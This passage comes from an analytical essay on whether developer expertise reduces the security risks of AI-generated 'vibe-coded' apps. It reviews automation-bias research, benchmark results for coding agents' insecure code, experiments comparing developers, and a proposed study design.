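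A related problem is complacency, or monitoring an automated system too little. In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that it affects both novices and experts, that simple practice doesn't cure it, and that it arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention. Supervising several agents seems much like that situation. In *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny's Podcast*, Willison (2026) described running four at once on different problems and being exhausted by about 11 a.m. Research reviewed in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* also finds complacency more likely when a system is highly reliable, so better agents may leave fewer flaws but make people worse at catching them.

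*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Accuracy fell from 79.7% with correct suggestions to 19.8% with wrong ones among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience made a large difference only when the suggestions were wrong, and even the most experienced group misjudged more than half of those cases. The size of the effect in a clinic is probably different, because the suggestions were simulated and wrong far more often than a real system's would be, and no patient's care depended on the answers.

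A missing permission check is more like a tumour that the AI doesn't mark. Sánchez also reports a small study in which ten breast-screening readers caught a median of 71% of such cancers working alone and 39% working with the AI.

Applying any of this to code requires an analogy, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes about the older industrial research it uses. Code reviewers may instead be too wary of AI-written code. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026), an experiment with 111 Master's students and 14 professionals, participants turned away from a security fix they had chosen once they were told an AI had written it. A more direct test would show one group of experienced developers a long run of good agent-written code followed by a few planted flaws, and show another group the flaws first. If both groups caught equally many, automation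 bias would be a weak objection to the idea that expertise lowers risk.

Relying on AI could also weaken experts' skills. Sánchez describes a Polish study in which experienced endoscopists working without AI found growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics adopted it and in 22.4% afterwards, although other changes over those months could explain the drop. Jha and colleagues note that there is still little evidence on how sustained vibe coding affects experienced engineers' ability to audit security-critical code. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), some practitioners expect large volumes of AI code to make reviews shallower and reviewers worse over time, while others think that checking AI's work makes them better at spotting subtle bugs.

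### Who answers for the result

Accountability is one reason to expect professionals to resist automation bias. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, cites flight simulations in which making people responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced the bias. Working in a crew didn't help, so adding a second reviewer may not solve the problem. Aytas argues that AI cannot take the blame, so an engineer must be able to say "I own it" and explain every meaningful decision in the code before asking a colleague to review it.

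The salon owner is also accountable to her customers, and may have more to lose than a salaried engineer. But accountability can improve checking only if the person is able to check. Deng and colleagues use the term "responsibility misalignment" for cases where the agent does most of the design and building, then leaves security review and maintenance to a user who may not be able to do either. Researchers could test whether accountability improves professionals' checking by telling some developers, chosen at random, that they will have to explain and maintain the agent's code, then comparing how many planted flaws each group catches.

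### Experts outside their specialty

Experience in one kind of programming doesn't make someone an expert in all of them. For this reason, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, rates each user's expertise by task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner in it. Agents make it easy for developers to work outside their expertise. A developer who has spent ten years on front ends can now have an agent write the database's access rules, and may find them convincing without knowing what such rules usually leave out.

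Developers may not often generate code outside their specialty, since most of those in Stack Overflow's 2026 survey generated it mainly in areas they already knew. If the same developers caught about as many flaws outside their specialty as within it, that would suggest their general sense of what can go wrong carries over, and the objection that expertise doesn't help in unfamiliar areas would be weak.

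### A simple model of volume

Suppose the experienced developer avoids all these problems and catches most flaws. The developer may still expose users to more flaws than the salon owner does, simply by releasing more software. A simple model shows how much more it would take:

flaws reaching users = flaws generated per app × (1 − share caught) × number of apps

The following numbers are illustrative. Six flaws per app is close to the average of 5.93 that Deng and colleagues found, but the apps they studied were already public, so builders may have removed other flaws before publishing them.

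The salon owner catches none and releases one app, so 6 × 1 × 1 = 6 flaws reach her customers. A developer who catches 80% releases 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 flaws per app, which is far better. After five apps, however, the total is 6 × 0.2 × 5 = 6, the same as hers. To find the break-even volume in general, set the two totals equal:

6 × (1 − share caught) × number of apps = 6

The sixes cancel, so the break-even number of apps is 1 / (1 − share of flaws caught). This holds for any number of flaws per app, as long as the AI generates the same number for both builders.

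| Share of flaws caught | Flaws shipped per app | Break-even number of apps | Chance that an app ships with at least one flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 3 | 2 | 98% |
| 80% | 1.2 | 5 | 74% |
| 90% | 0.6 | 10 | 47% |
| 99% | 0.06 | 100 | 6% |

The last column assumes that the developer catches or misses each flaw independently. The column matters because one serious flaw can be enough to expose a whole database. A developer who catches 80% of flaws still releases about three in four apps with at least one flaw, so an audit that reports only the share of apps with a flaw would make that developer look barely better than the salon owner.

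For a careful reviewer, even a small lapse matters, because catching 80% of flaws instead of 90% doubles the number left in each app. Having more code to review can cause much bigger lapses. Suppose a developer used to read all 200 lines written each day and caught 80% of the flaws, but agents now write 2,000 lines and the developer still reads 200. If the flaws are spread evenly, the share caught falls to 8%, and the developer breaks even with the salon owner at barely more than one app. A sensible developer would do somewhat better by reading the login and payment code first.

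In the same formula, asking for protections and choosing a safe setup reduce the flaws generated, and restraint reduces the number of apps released. If good prompts cut the developer's flaws from six to three per app, the break-even volume doubles to ten apps. But if the salon owner's app builder automatically caught half of her six flaws, a developer with ordinary prompts and an 80% catch rate would match her total after two and a half apps.

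Experts plausibly ship more than non-developers. Willison, who has vibe-coded hundreds of tools, said in April that he could produce 10,000 lines of code in a day. But many such tools are tiny, and the objection depends on how many apps with real users each group releases and how many flaws remain in each app. If experts released five times as many apps and caught some, but less than 80%, of the flaws that non-developers miss, they would be safer per app but do more harm in total.

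Even that depends on exposure, meaning who uses each app and what data it holds. A rough way to include exposure is to multiply each app's flaws by the number of people whose details it stores. With 500 customers, the salon's app scores 6 × 500 = 3,000. The developer's five apps score the same in total if each also holds 500 people's details, but only 6 if they are personal tools that hold only the developer's details. If the developer instead builds a single app for a clinic with 10,000 patients, it scores 1.2 × 10,000 = 12,000. That is four times the salon's score with a fifth of the flaws, before any allowance for medical records being more sensitive than a salon's.

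### When only the builder can get hurt

Low exposure is also the best reason not to worry about most of what non-developers make, and it is why Willison is so relaxed about personal tools. If a hundred people each build a meal planner with six flaws, and each planner holds only its builder's details, their combined score is 600, a fifth of the salon's.

These tools also let people get software for needs too unusual for any company to serve. Among sessions that produced code, Anthropic found hard evidence, such as passing tests, that users got what they wanted in 34% of sessions by people in software jobs and 29% of those by people in other jobs. Anthropic sells the tool and used its own models to judge success from the transcripts, and a session can count as a success even if the app is badly insecure. Still, the gap is small, and a rule that only programmers may build software would deprive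 everyone else of much of this benefit to prevent harm that, for a private meal planner, is minimal.

The argument covers fewer tools than it seems to, because an app with one user can still hold many people's data. If the salon owner makes a customer list for her own use and puts it at a public web address, a leak would harm her customers. Personal tools also spread, as friends ask for a copy or a colleague starts using one at work. Most of the apps that Deng and colleagues collected weren't public, but their collection doesn't separate non-developers from experts. The low-stakes view would hold up if a sample of non-developers' projects turned out to be mostly private and to contain little about anyone else. The number of Lovable users who are building a business gives some reason to fear that many such projects are instead public and full of strangers' details.

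## How secure AI agents' code is before anyone checks it

The simple model above starts from the number of flaws an AI generates per app, before anyone catches them. Researchers can estimate this number by giving an agent a task, letting it finish without help, and then attacking the result. The salon owner receives roughly the same unchecked code.

### How SusVibes works

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) built from security mistakes that people had made in open-source projects. The researchers collected more than 20,000 commits that fixed vulnerabilities. For each one they used, they took the version just before the fix, in which the feature worked but was unsafe, and had an agent remove the feature. Another agent wrote a request for the missing feature that described what it should do but left out security.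 The agent under test gets this request and the rest of the project, which averages 236,000 lines, and has to write the feature again. It can run and revise its code for up to 200 steps, without help.

Zhao and colleagues then run functional tests, which check that the feature works, and security tests, which check whether the original flaw is back. The security tests usually come from the developers who fixed that flaw. The benchmark includes a task only if the old unsafe version passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, and the repaired version passed both. The team also read every security test and rewrote those that would have rejected a different but equally safe solution.

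By design, the people who first wrote these features would score 100% for function and 0% for security. The benchmark measures how often agents avoid a mistake that somebody made before, so it can't show whether agents write less secure code than people do.

The current version has 186 tasks, down from 200. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, wrote a working feature for 57.0% of them when it ran in SWE-agent, a research agent. Only 11.8% of the tasks ended with a feature that was both working and secure, so 79.3% of the working features still had the flaw. None of the 12 combinations of agent and model produced a working, secure feature for more than 12.9% of the tasks, even with a general reminder to consider security, which the salon owner wouldn't think to give.

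One of the tasks is to write a function that checks passwords in Django, a popular framework for building websites. The secure version takes about the same time whether or not there is a usable password to check. Claude's version returned immediately when there wasn't one. Nobody would notice this by logging in, but an attacker who timed the responses could work out which usernames exist.

### Newer models on the same tasks

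These scores are now out of date. Endor Labs, which sells a security tool for coding agents, has kept rerunning the SusVibes tasks with newer models. Its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* lists results up to May 2026, and *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) and *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) add the strongest models of the late summer. The last column of the table gives the share of working features that were secure.

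| Agent and model | Reported | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4 | February 2026 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 13% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 14% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 73.7% | 14.5% | 20% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | By September 2026 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |
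| Codex, GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 63.1% | 21.8% | 35% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 62.6% | 22.4% | 36% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | By September 2026 | 67.6% | 20.1% | 30% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |

The last column matters most to the salon owner, who will keep any feature that works. With Claude Sonnet 4, 87% of the working features still had the flaw, compared with 57% for Fable 5.1. The best models' rate of insecure code has fallen considerably, mostly because of improvements in Anthropic's models. The rate for OpenAI's models started higher, dipped with GPT-5.6 Sol and then rose to about the same level.

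In the table, the share of all tasks that ended in working but unsafe code rose from 39% with Claude Sonnet 4 to 50% with Fable 5.1. Older models more often produced visibly broken code, which even a non-developer would reject. In *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, Haynes (2026) compares accepting an agent's work because it passes the functional tests to flipping a coin.

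Small differences between rows mean little, because Endor Labs puts the uncertainty on a score at two to three points. The company has also revised its scoring, and GPT-5.4's security score has gone from 17.3% in the first snapshot to 21.8% now. Agents get no credit for recovering the known fix instead of working one out, because the projects are public and the fix may have been in a model's training data. Without this rule, Opus 5 would have scored 46.4% for security, while GPT-6 Astra's score would not have changed.

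Some of the progress is in the kind of check that the salon's app lacks. Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices, can show its error log, which may contain sensitive data. The original developers served the log as a plain file, and plain files bypassed the login. Fable 5.1 read the project's login code before writing anything, noticed the bypass, and put the log behind the login. No other combination that Endor Labs tested got this task right.

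### Different tasks give very different rates

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, October 2026) is a broader test, with 450 tasks in seven programming languages built from 150 real vulnerabilities. The task instructions never mention security. Five of the six models completed about 90% of the tasks, but the best for security, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that both worked and was secure for only 25.1%. Several of the researchers work on Alibaba's Qwen models. They tested one of these models and also used it to help write the tasks, but it ranked in the middle.

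Each vulnerability appears in three versions, in which the agent fills in a function, writes a whole file or rebuilds a larger part of the project. The models finished fewer of the larger jobs but were at least as likely to do them securely as the small ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to reproduce the unsafe design around it, while an agent building the whole part can choose its own checks. This is mildly encouraging for the salon owner, whose app is built from scratch.

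In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), another test from the same month, Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 did far better, writing working and secure code in 86.7% of attempts at 48 tasks. The instructions covered only what the code should do. The model is different, but the choice of tasks probably explains most of the gap. SusVibes contains only features that somebody once got wrong, and Wu and colleagues deliberately picked harder cases from public records, favouring long fixes in large projects. Much of a booking app, such as its layout and calendar, offers no comparable chance to make a mistake. None of these percentages shows how often agents write secure code for ordinary software.

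### What agents avoid and what they miss

In the test closest to the salon owner's situation, agents built whole apps. Tenzai, a security start-up, gave Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Replit and Devin the same prompts for three apps and found 69 vulnerabilities in the 15 results, an average of 4.6 per app, according to SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested*.

None of the apps was exploitable through SQL injection, the attack that the salon's search box could allow, or through cross-site scripting, in which an attacker runs their own code in other visitors' browsers. The agents used the standard defences against both.

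The agents did worse where the right behaviour depends on what the app is for. Four of the five let customers order a negative number of items, and three accepted products with a negative price. They handled basic permissions well but made mistakes as the rules got more complicated. All five also failed Tenzai's test for server-side request forgery, a flaw that lets an attacker make the server send requests to any address they choose.

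The agents also left out protections that nobody had requested. An abstract for a talk at AppSec Day Israel lists some of them, including limits on login attempts, without which an attacker can keep guessing passwords. Tenzai researcher Ori David told Holmes and McLaughlin, in *Anthropic and OpenAI's Coding Tools Produce Websites with Security Flaws*, that the company had wanted to find the most secure tool but found no winner.

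Three apps per agent are too few to rank the tools, and Tenzai found the flaws with its own product, so it has an interest in the result. The pattern is more convincing because Wu and colleagues found a similar one with newer models. Across all six models, the code was both working and secure in 34.3% of attempts where the danger was a memory error, 23.9% for injection, 18.3% for access control, 2.4% for server-side request forgery and 0.7% for information exposure (revealing data that the app should withhold). Their explanation is that a memory check is part of writing the code well, whereas who may see which data, as with the salon's bookings, is a policy that the code doesn't contain.

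More effort from the agent doesn't close the gap between working code and secure code. In one task, the model Kimi K3 wrote a feature for importing archives, tested it, fixed a bug it found and expanded its own tests from 27 checks to 33. The result passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because an uploaded file could create any objects its author wanted inside the program. Some models used about twice as many steps as Claude Fable 5 and still wrote secure code in fewer tasks.

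### Veracode's repeated tests

Veracode, which sells tools for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, has run the same kind of security test on AI-generated code since 2025 and found almost no progress. In its first report, more than 100 models were tested on 80 coding tasks and introduced a vulnerability in 45% of cases, according to Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025). The secure share was still about 55% in Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) and 56% in its July report, *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026).

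The July results ranged from 30% for Java to 63% for Python. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 68%. Its successor scored only two points higher overall, despite a 15-point gain in Python, according to Veracode's *GPT-5.6 Sol Shows Why a Better Model Isn’t a Uniformly Safer Model*.

An average over so many models can hide improvement at the top, but the best ones differ by only two points. More importantly, Veracode, unlike SusVibes, tests models on their own, so they can't explore a project, as Fable 5.1 did when it found the login bypass, or run their code and try again. Few people now build apps with a model alone, so Veracode's flat scores are weak evidence that coding agents haven't improved.

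Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026) gives a pass rate of 15% for cross-site scripting, yet Tenzai didn't find that flaw in any app. This may also be because Veracode tested bare models. A complete web app usually rests on a framework, a ready-made base of code, and many frameworks make visitors' text harmless by default. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) had both agents build the same web app, ran 33 attacks on the results, and also concluded that the scores "mostly tell a framework story". If so, a platform that picks a safe framework for the salon owner protects her from some flaws whatever the model does.

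### Copying flaws that are already there

When agents change an app after its first version, they also learn from the code already there. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents identical tasks in projects where similar code was either safe or unsafe. Across 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects, the share of secure solutions was on average 35.4% lower when the similar code was unsafe. The models affected included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

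The effect was much smaller for web back ends, which are more like the salon's. There, unsafe neighbouring apps lowered the share of results that both worked and were secure by an average of 3.4%, compared with no neighbours.

When the same researchers asked the agents to review the unsafe C and C++ code they had just written, the agents spotted the flaw in 69.9% of cases. So the agents often have the knowledge they need but don't apply it while writing, and a user who knows to ask for a review could catch some of these flaws.

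### Adding a skilled user and a live site

None of these tests included a user, so they can't show how many of the flaws an experienced developer would catch. Deng and colleagues make the same point about earlier research, saying that insecure output doesn't necessarily lead to insecure software, because developers may correct it during review.

Review on that scale is expensive, though. Fable 5.1 produced 156 working features on Endor Labs' version of SusVibes, of which 67 were secure, and nobody can tell which ones without checking them all. Haynes estimates that checking them would cost $7,800, assuming half an hour per feature and $100 an hour for the engineer, compared with $672 for the computing. Nobody has tested whether half an hour is enough to find the flaws in the 89 insecure features, and a flaw like Django's timing difference is easy to miss.

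The scores also don't show how much harm a flaw would do in a live system. The Django flaw reveals which usernames exist and the salon's would reveal customers' details, but each would count as one failure. The harm would depend on how exposed the app is and on any protection the hosting adds. Code that passes may also still be insecure. Sun and colleagues describe such tests as giving an upper bound on security, because they try only the attacks their designers thought of.

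Most of the tests also start from an established project, where experienced people have already decided how logins work and where to store data. Deng and colleagues argue that results from such projects don't carry over to apps that an agent builds from scratch, because the agent makes those decisions too, usually without much human review.

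## Experiments comparing people with different levels of experience

To find out how many of an agent's flaws an experienced developer would prevent or catch, researchers have to let people build software and then attack it. Several teams have done this with participants who used AI tools. In the experiments that measured security, all the participants could already program, so the comparison is between more and less experienced developers and doesn't include anyone like the salon owner.

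### 159 developers build a login page

For *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) hired developers on the freelance site Upwork to write the main functions of a small website where users register, log in, and add or delete links on a personal list. The final sample had 53 people in each of three groups. One group worked without AI, one used the free version of Google's Gemini chatbot, and one used the paid version. The researchers told everyone to pay attention to security but did not tell them that the study was about AI.

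Two researchers then scored each of the 138 working apps from 0 to 5, giving one point for storing passwords safely and one for each of four flaws the app avoided. Two of the flaws, SQL injection and cross-site scripting, also came up in Tenzai's test. The third is cross-site request forgery, in which another website gets a logged-in visitor's browser to send a request the visitor didn't intend. The fourth is improper input validation, which means accepting data without checking that it has the right form.

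The average score was 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. The differences were not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain them. The table shows the share of working apps with each flaw.

| Flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
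| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Improper input validation | 83% | 90% | 78% |

Gemini seems to have helped mainly with passwords. Almost every app was vulnerable to cross-site request forgery, with or without AI, and only four participants reported doing anything to prevent it. The score does not cover broken access control, the flaw in the salon's app, so an app that let one user delete another's links would not have scored lower for it.

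### What experience was worth

The participants had been programming for one to 40 years, with a median of five. Those with more experience wrote significantly more secure apps. Each extra standard deviation of experience, about five years in this sample, multiplied the odds of passing a check by 1.43 according to the paper's text, but by 1.23 according to its results table.

Both estimates of the effect of experience are small. The average app passed 41% of the checks, and five more years of experience would raise that to about 46% on the lower estimate and 50% on the higher one, a gain of between a quarter and just under half a point out of five. The correlation between experience and score was 0.2, which roughly means that, in a random pair of these developers, the more experienced one would have the more secure app about 56% of the time, ignoring ties.

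The group using paid Gemini averaged 0.45 points more than the group without AI, a difference about as large as the effect of experience. The effect of experience was statistically significant and the effect of Gemini narrowly missed significance, but because the two are similar in size, that contrast means less than it seems to.

Jost and colleagues conclude that Gemini cannot fully substitute for programming experience, but their statistical model estimates a single effect of experience across all three groups. It therefore doesn't test whether the gap between more and less experienced developers was narrower among those who used Gemini, as it would be if Gemini were substituting for experience. The result shows that experience helps developers write secure code in general, but not how much it helps them when they use AI, which is what the common claim is about.

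The common claim is also about people who know the pitfalls, and years of programming only roughly indicate who does. The researchers asked separately about security experience, which could be anything from a course to a job at a security company. The 82 people with security experience scored 1.95 on average, slightly below the 2.20 of the 56 without it. Without AI, the two groups scored almost the same (1.81 and 1.80). With paid Gemini, those with security experience scored 2.00 and those without it scored 2.68.

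That difference could easily be noise, because only 19 of the people with paid Gemini had no security experience. Jost and colleagues suggest that people with a security background may be overconfident, and that people without one may have relied more on Gemini's advice. One participant trusted Gemini's code because they didn't know enough to tell whether it was insecure. Security experience, the experiment's closest measure of knowing the pitfalls, brought no measurable benefit.

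Participants in each group rated the security of their own app above five on average on a seven-point scale, although the apps passed about two in five checks.

Three features of the experiment limit what it can show about vibe coding. First, Upwork screened participants for Python skills, so the sample leaves out people who can't program, for whom inexperience would presumably matter most. Second, the researchers told everyone to attend to security, which gave the less experienced participants a reminder that the salon owner never gets. Third, Gemini was a chatbot, and participants had to move its code into their own project. They reported adopting a little over half of its suggestions, so they were choosing which code to use instead of pressing "Accept All".

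### Professionals who rarely asked about security

Experienced developers are supposed to know what to ask for. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) examined whether professionals actually ask for it. They gave 44 professional developers two Java tasks and told them that security would count. Each developer did one task with GitHub Copilot, an assistant built into the code editor, and the other without AI. The easier task was to open a secure connection to a server, and the harder one was to get a user's permission to read information from their Gmail account.

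Copilot helped developers get the harder program working (20 of 22 succeeded with it, compared with 10 of 22 without it). But none of the 44 developers wrote a fully secure program for either task. In the easier task, for instance, nobody's program checked that the server's name matched its certificate, so an attacker with a certificate for a different server could have impersonated it. More experienced developers were more likely to get the harder program working, but even the most experienced left security flaws in theirs.

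Nobody reached the pass mark, so it is a poor way to compare participants, since a program with one flaw and a program with five both fail. The prompts are more informative. Only seven developers mentioned security to Copilot, and five of them had copied the phrase from the task description. The two who raised it deliberately had both rated their own knowledge of the relevant security protocols as high. One asked Copilot to double-check its work for security, and Copilot replaced code that would have accepted any certificate. The other asked for a security review, got several recommendations and submitted the program without acting on them.

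Security knowledge may well help people ask the right question, which is a premise of the argument for expertise, but most of these professionals never asked it. Two people are far too few to measure how much the knowledge helps.

### Vibe coding with the code hidden

Programming knowledge could also help someone who never looks at the code. In *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026) tested this on 100 university students in Zurich. All had taken an introductory computer science course and used AI for programming. They built or extended three small apps by prompting Claude Sonnet 4 on a platform that hid the code.

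The students tried out a working example of each app and had to explain to the agent what it did. They got no written description, because they could have pasted it into the prompt. Two of the apps were realistic, including a meal planner. The third was a toy app with deliberately uninformative labels, so that the model couldn't guess its purpose. A grader scored how well each feature worked, without knowing whose app it was. The students also took a short computer science test and a reasoning test, and wrote an essay explaining a technical concept to a general reader.

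Computer science and writing scores both predicted how good the apps were, with correlations of 0.39 and 0.29. By the same rough conversion as before, if two students had different computer science scores, the one with the better score would build the better app about 63% of the time. General ability explains some of this. After Thorgeirsson and colleagues adjusted for the reasoning test, the correlation with computer science fell to 0.28 but remained significant, while the correlation with writing fell to 0.19 and was no longer significant. The students who used AI most often did somewhat worse, possibly because weaker writers rely on it more.

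This is the best evidence so far that programming knowledge is useful in vibe coding in the strict sense. The students couldn't inspect the code, so their knowledge could only have helped them decide what to ask for and how to test the result. Thorgeirsson and colleagues think that computer science may teach people to break a problem into parts, or give them more precise words for prompts. They add that a correlation can't show that the knowledge caused the better apps.

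The study didn't score security, and the apps offered little to attack. Each was a single web page with no server, so it had no login to bypass and no database of other people's details. A student could get full marks without considering who should be allowed to see what. Students who can describe a meal planner precisely may also be more likely to remember to ask for a permission check, but the experiment didn't test that.

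The advantage would probably be larger between the salon owner and a professional than it is in this sample, which includes no one like either of them. Most of the students would count as novice developers at best.

### Three older experiments that disagree

Earlier, researchers mostly studied whether AI made programmers' code less secure. Teams led by Perry, Sandoval and Asare each compared people with and without an AI assistant. The table is based on summaries by Jost and colleagues and Mousavi and colleagues.

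| Experiment | Participants | Tool and task | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues | 47 students and professionals | OpenAI's Codex; five security tasks in Python, JavaScript and C | Less secure code, and more people who overrated its security |
| Sandoval and colleagues | 58 students | Codex; a shopping list in C | Critical bugs at a rate at most 10% higher |
| Asare and colleagues | 25 students and professionals | GitHub Copilot; a sign-in and a transaction feature in C | More secure code on the harder problem, no difference on the easier one |

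The Codex in the table was an early model that completed code, and today's coding agent of the same name is a different product.

One reason for the disagreement is that different tasks lead to different mistakes. In *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?*, Sandoval (2026) writes of his own experiment that C "punishes everyone". Programmers manage memory by hand in C, so they write plenty of dangerous bugs with or without AI, and when both groups make many errors, a difference between them can be hard to see. He suspected that the result could be reversed for the back end of a website, where injection and login flaws are more common. Perry's tasks were security problems in three languages, and there the people with AI did worse. But Jost and colleagues later used a web back end and found slightly higher scores with AI, so the type of task can't be the whole explanation.

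The tools differed too. Perry and Sandoval used different versions of Codex, and Jost and colleagues tested a chatbot released in 2024. The groups were also small. With 25 people, only a very large effect would stand out from ordinary differences between programmers.

Researchers also measure different things. In *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans to LLM-generated Code*, Egli and Balebako (2026) blame much of the conflict in this field on inconsistent methods. They recommend giving every side the same instructions, comparing people with similar expertise, and testing whether code works before assessing its security.

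The last rule makes sense because a broken program can look secure by doing nothing, but it can also bias the comparison. Jost and colleagues scored 50 of the 53 apps from the paid Gemini group and only 41 from the free one. If paid Gemini helped weaker developers finish an app that could be scored, their apps would have lowered that group's average, while the apps of similar developers in the other groups were left out. The problem would be worse in an experiment that included the salon owner, because without AI she would have no app to score.

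*Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) reports that participants in Perry's study who trusted the AI less and put more work into their prompts wrote more secure code. Jost and colleagues add that Perry's participants with security experience were less inclined to trust and copy the AI's output. If the same held for agents, this caution would be one way in which knowing the pitfalls protects people. In Jost and colleagues' own experiment, however, security experience brought no such advantage, perhaps because the chatbot's advice had improved and distrusting it no longer helped.

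### From suggestions to agents

Early AI assistants suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed, so the programmer saw almost all the code and decided whether to keep it. Agents have largely removed that step, as in the vibe coding sessions that Baumann and colleagues identified.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared people who did a web development task with a coding agent to people who used a chatbot and wrote the code themselves. The agent group did better on the first task but understood their code less well, and they were no better at extending it afterwards. They still preferred the agent. Jost's participants also used a chatbot. If the same thing happens in security work, the experienced participants may have understood their code better than they would have with an agent, and so caught more flaws.

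*The Vibe Shift in Software Engineering* (Aribe and Labastida, 2026) comes closer to vibe coding. In the experiment, 15 professional developers and 15 advanced students each did three tasks, one by hand, one with an assistant such as Copilot and one entirely by conversation with an AI. Conversation was the fastest, taking 27% less time than coding by hand, but it also produced the most vulnerabilities. The researchers counted these with static analysis, which often misses broken access control, and the tasks, which included a stock-keeping program and a form, made no mention of users who must not see each other's data. Everyone was proficient in Python and JavaScript, so the experiment shows that people who can program also produce more vulnerabilities when they work this way, which counts against the idea that skill alone makes the practice safe.

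A more basic problem with using the old experiments as evidence about the risk gap is that they compare programming with AI to programming without it. The salon owner can't build her app without AI, and most professionals now use it anyway, so the relevant comparison is between two people using the same agent. Since the early experiments, better agents should have helped both builders, while any decline in checking would have hurt mainly the experienced developer, who used to catch some mistakes. We can't tell from a study of Codex which change is bigger.

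### The missing experiment

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have given non-developers and professionals the same task with the same agent and measured the security of the results. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* covers 266 sources published up to 9 September but reports no finding on how novices and experts differ, because its categories record whom a source is about and don't compare groups. Fawzy and colleagues compare such groups, but in a survey. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), an observational study of 15 engineers working with AI, found that experience didn't reliably predict security, but all 15 were professionals. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) used 400 web apps that agents built from fixed prompts, so it had no human builders to compare.

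Researchers could recruit non-developers, and developers with perhaps five or more years of professional work. Everyone would build something like the salon's booking app with the same agent and the same version of the model. As in Thorgeirsson and colleagues' study, participants would see a working example and describe it in their own words. The instructions would not mention security, because some of Mousavi's participants copied the word into their prompts. But participants would be told that customers' names and phone numbers will go into the app, so that anyone inclined to worry about security has a reason to.

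Researchers can't assign people to be experienced, so developers and non-developers will also differ in other ways, such as age or comfort with computers. But researchers can randomly decide who sees the code. Half of each group would work in a normal tool, where they can read as much or as little of the code as they like, and half in a tool that hides it. Comparing the two halves of the developer group would show how much access to the code helps them. Comparing developers who can't see the code with non-developers would show how much the rest of their knowledge helps, including knowing what to ask for and what to test.

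The agent should also build the app several times from a fixed description with no human help. Human involvement might make an app less secure than one the agent builds alone, since detailed technical prompts backfired in the test by Deng and colleagues.

Testers who don't know who built which app would then attack them all, checking the permissions by hand. Saving the first and last versions of each app would also help separate the effect of better requests, which would keep flaws out of a developer's first version, from the effect of checking, which would remove flaws later. Participants should also say whether they would put the app online as it is, which would give some measure of restraint.

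The number of people needed depends on the size of the gap. Suppose the researchers compare the share of apps with at least one serious flaw, p₁ in one group and p₂ in another. With the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), each group needs about

7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people. If 90% of non-developers' apps had a serious flaw and 70% of developers' apps did, that is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.21) / 0.04, or 59 people per group. With four groups, the experiment needs about 240 people. For a gap of ten points, 90% against 80%, it needs 196 per group and nearly 800 people in all. Counting flaws instead of recording only whether an app has any would probably bring these numbers down.

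If developers outperformed non-developers by the same margin with and without access to the code, their advantage would come from things that a checklist or a stricter app builder could partly supply to the salon owner. If they did better only when they could see the code, experience would protect only people who use it to read the code, and an expert who vibe codes in the strict sense would be no safer than the salon owner. If developers did no better than non-developers even with access to the code, either the common claim would be wrong for this kind of app or the agent would have become good enough that there was little left to catch. The apps the agent built alone would help distinguish between those two explanations.

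A single afternoon's work would still say nothing about how many apps each group releases, which only a longer study could show.

Recruiting is probably the main obstacle. Jost and colleagues got 159 usable participants from 2,138 invitations on Upwork. At that rate, finding the developers for the smaller version of this experiment would take about 1,600 invitations. The software is less of a problem. *VibeJam* (2026) is a platform for user studies in which people build websites with an agent and review its changes. Researchers can add their own tasks, though a useful one for this experiment would need logins and stored data.

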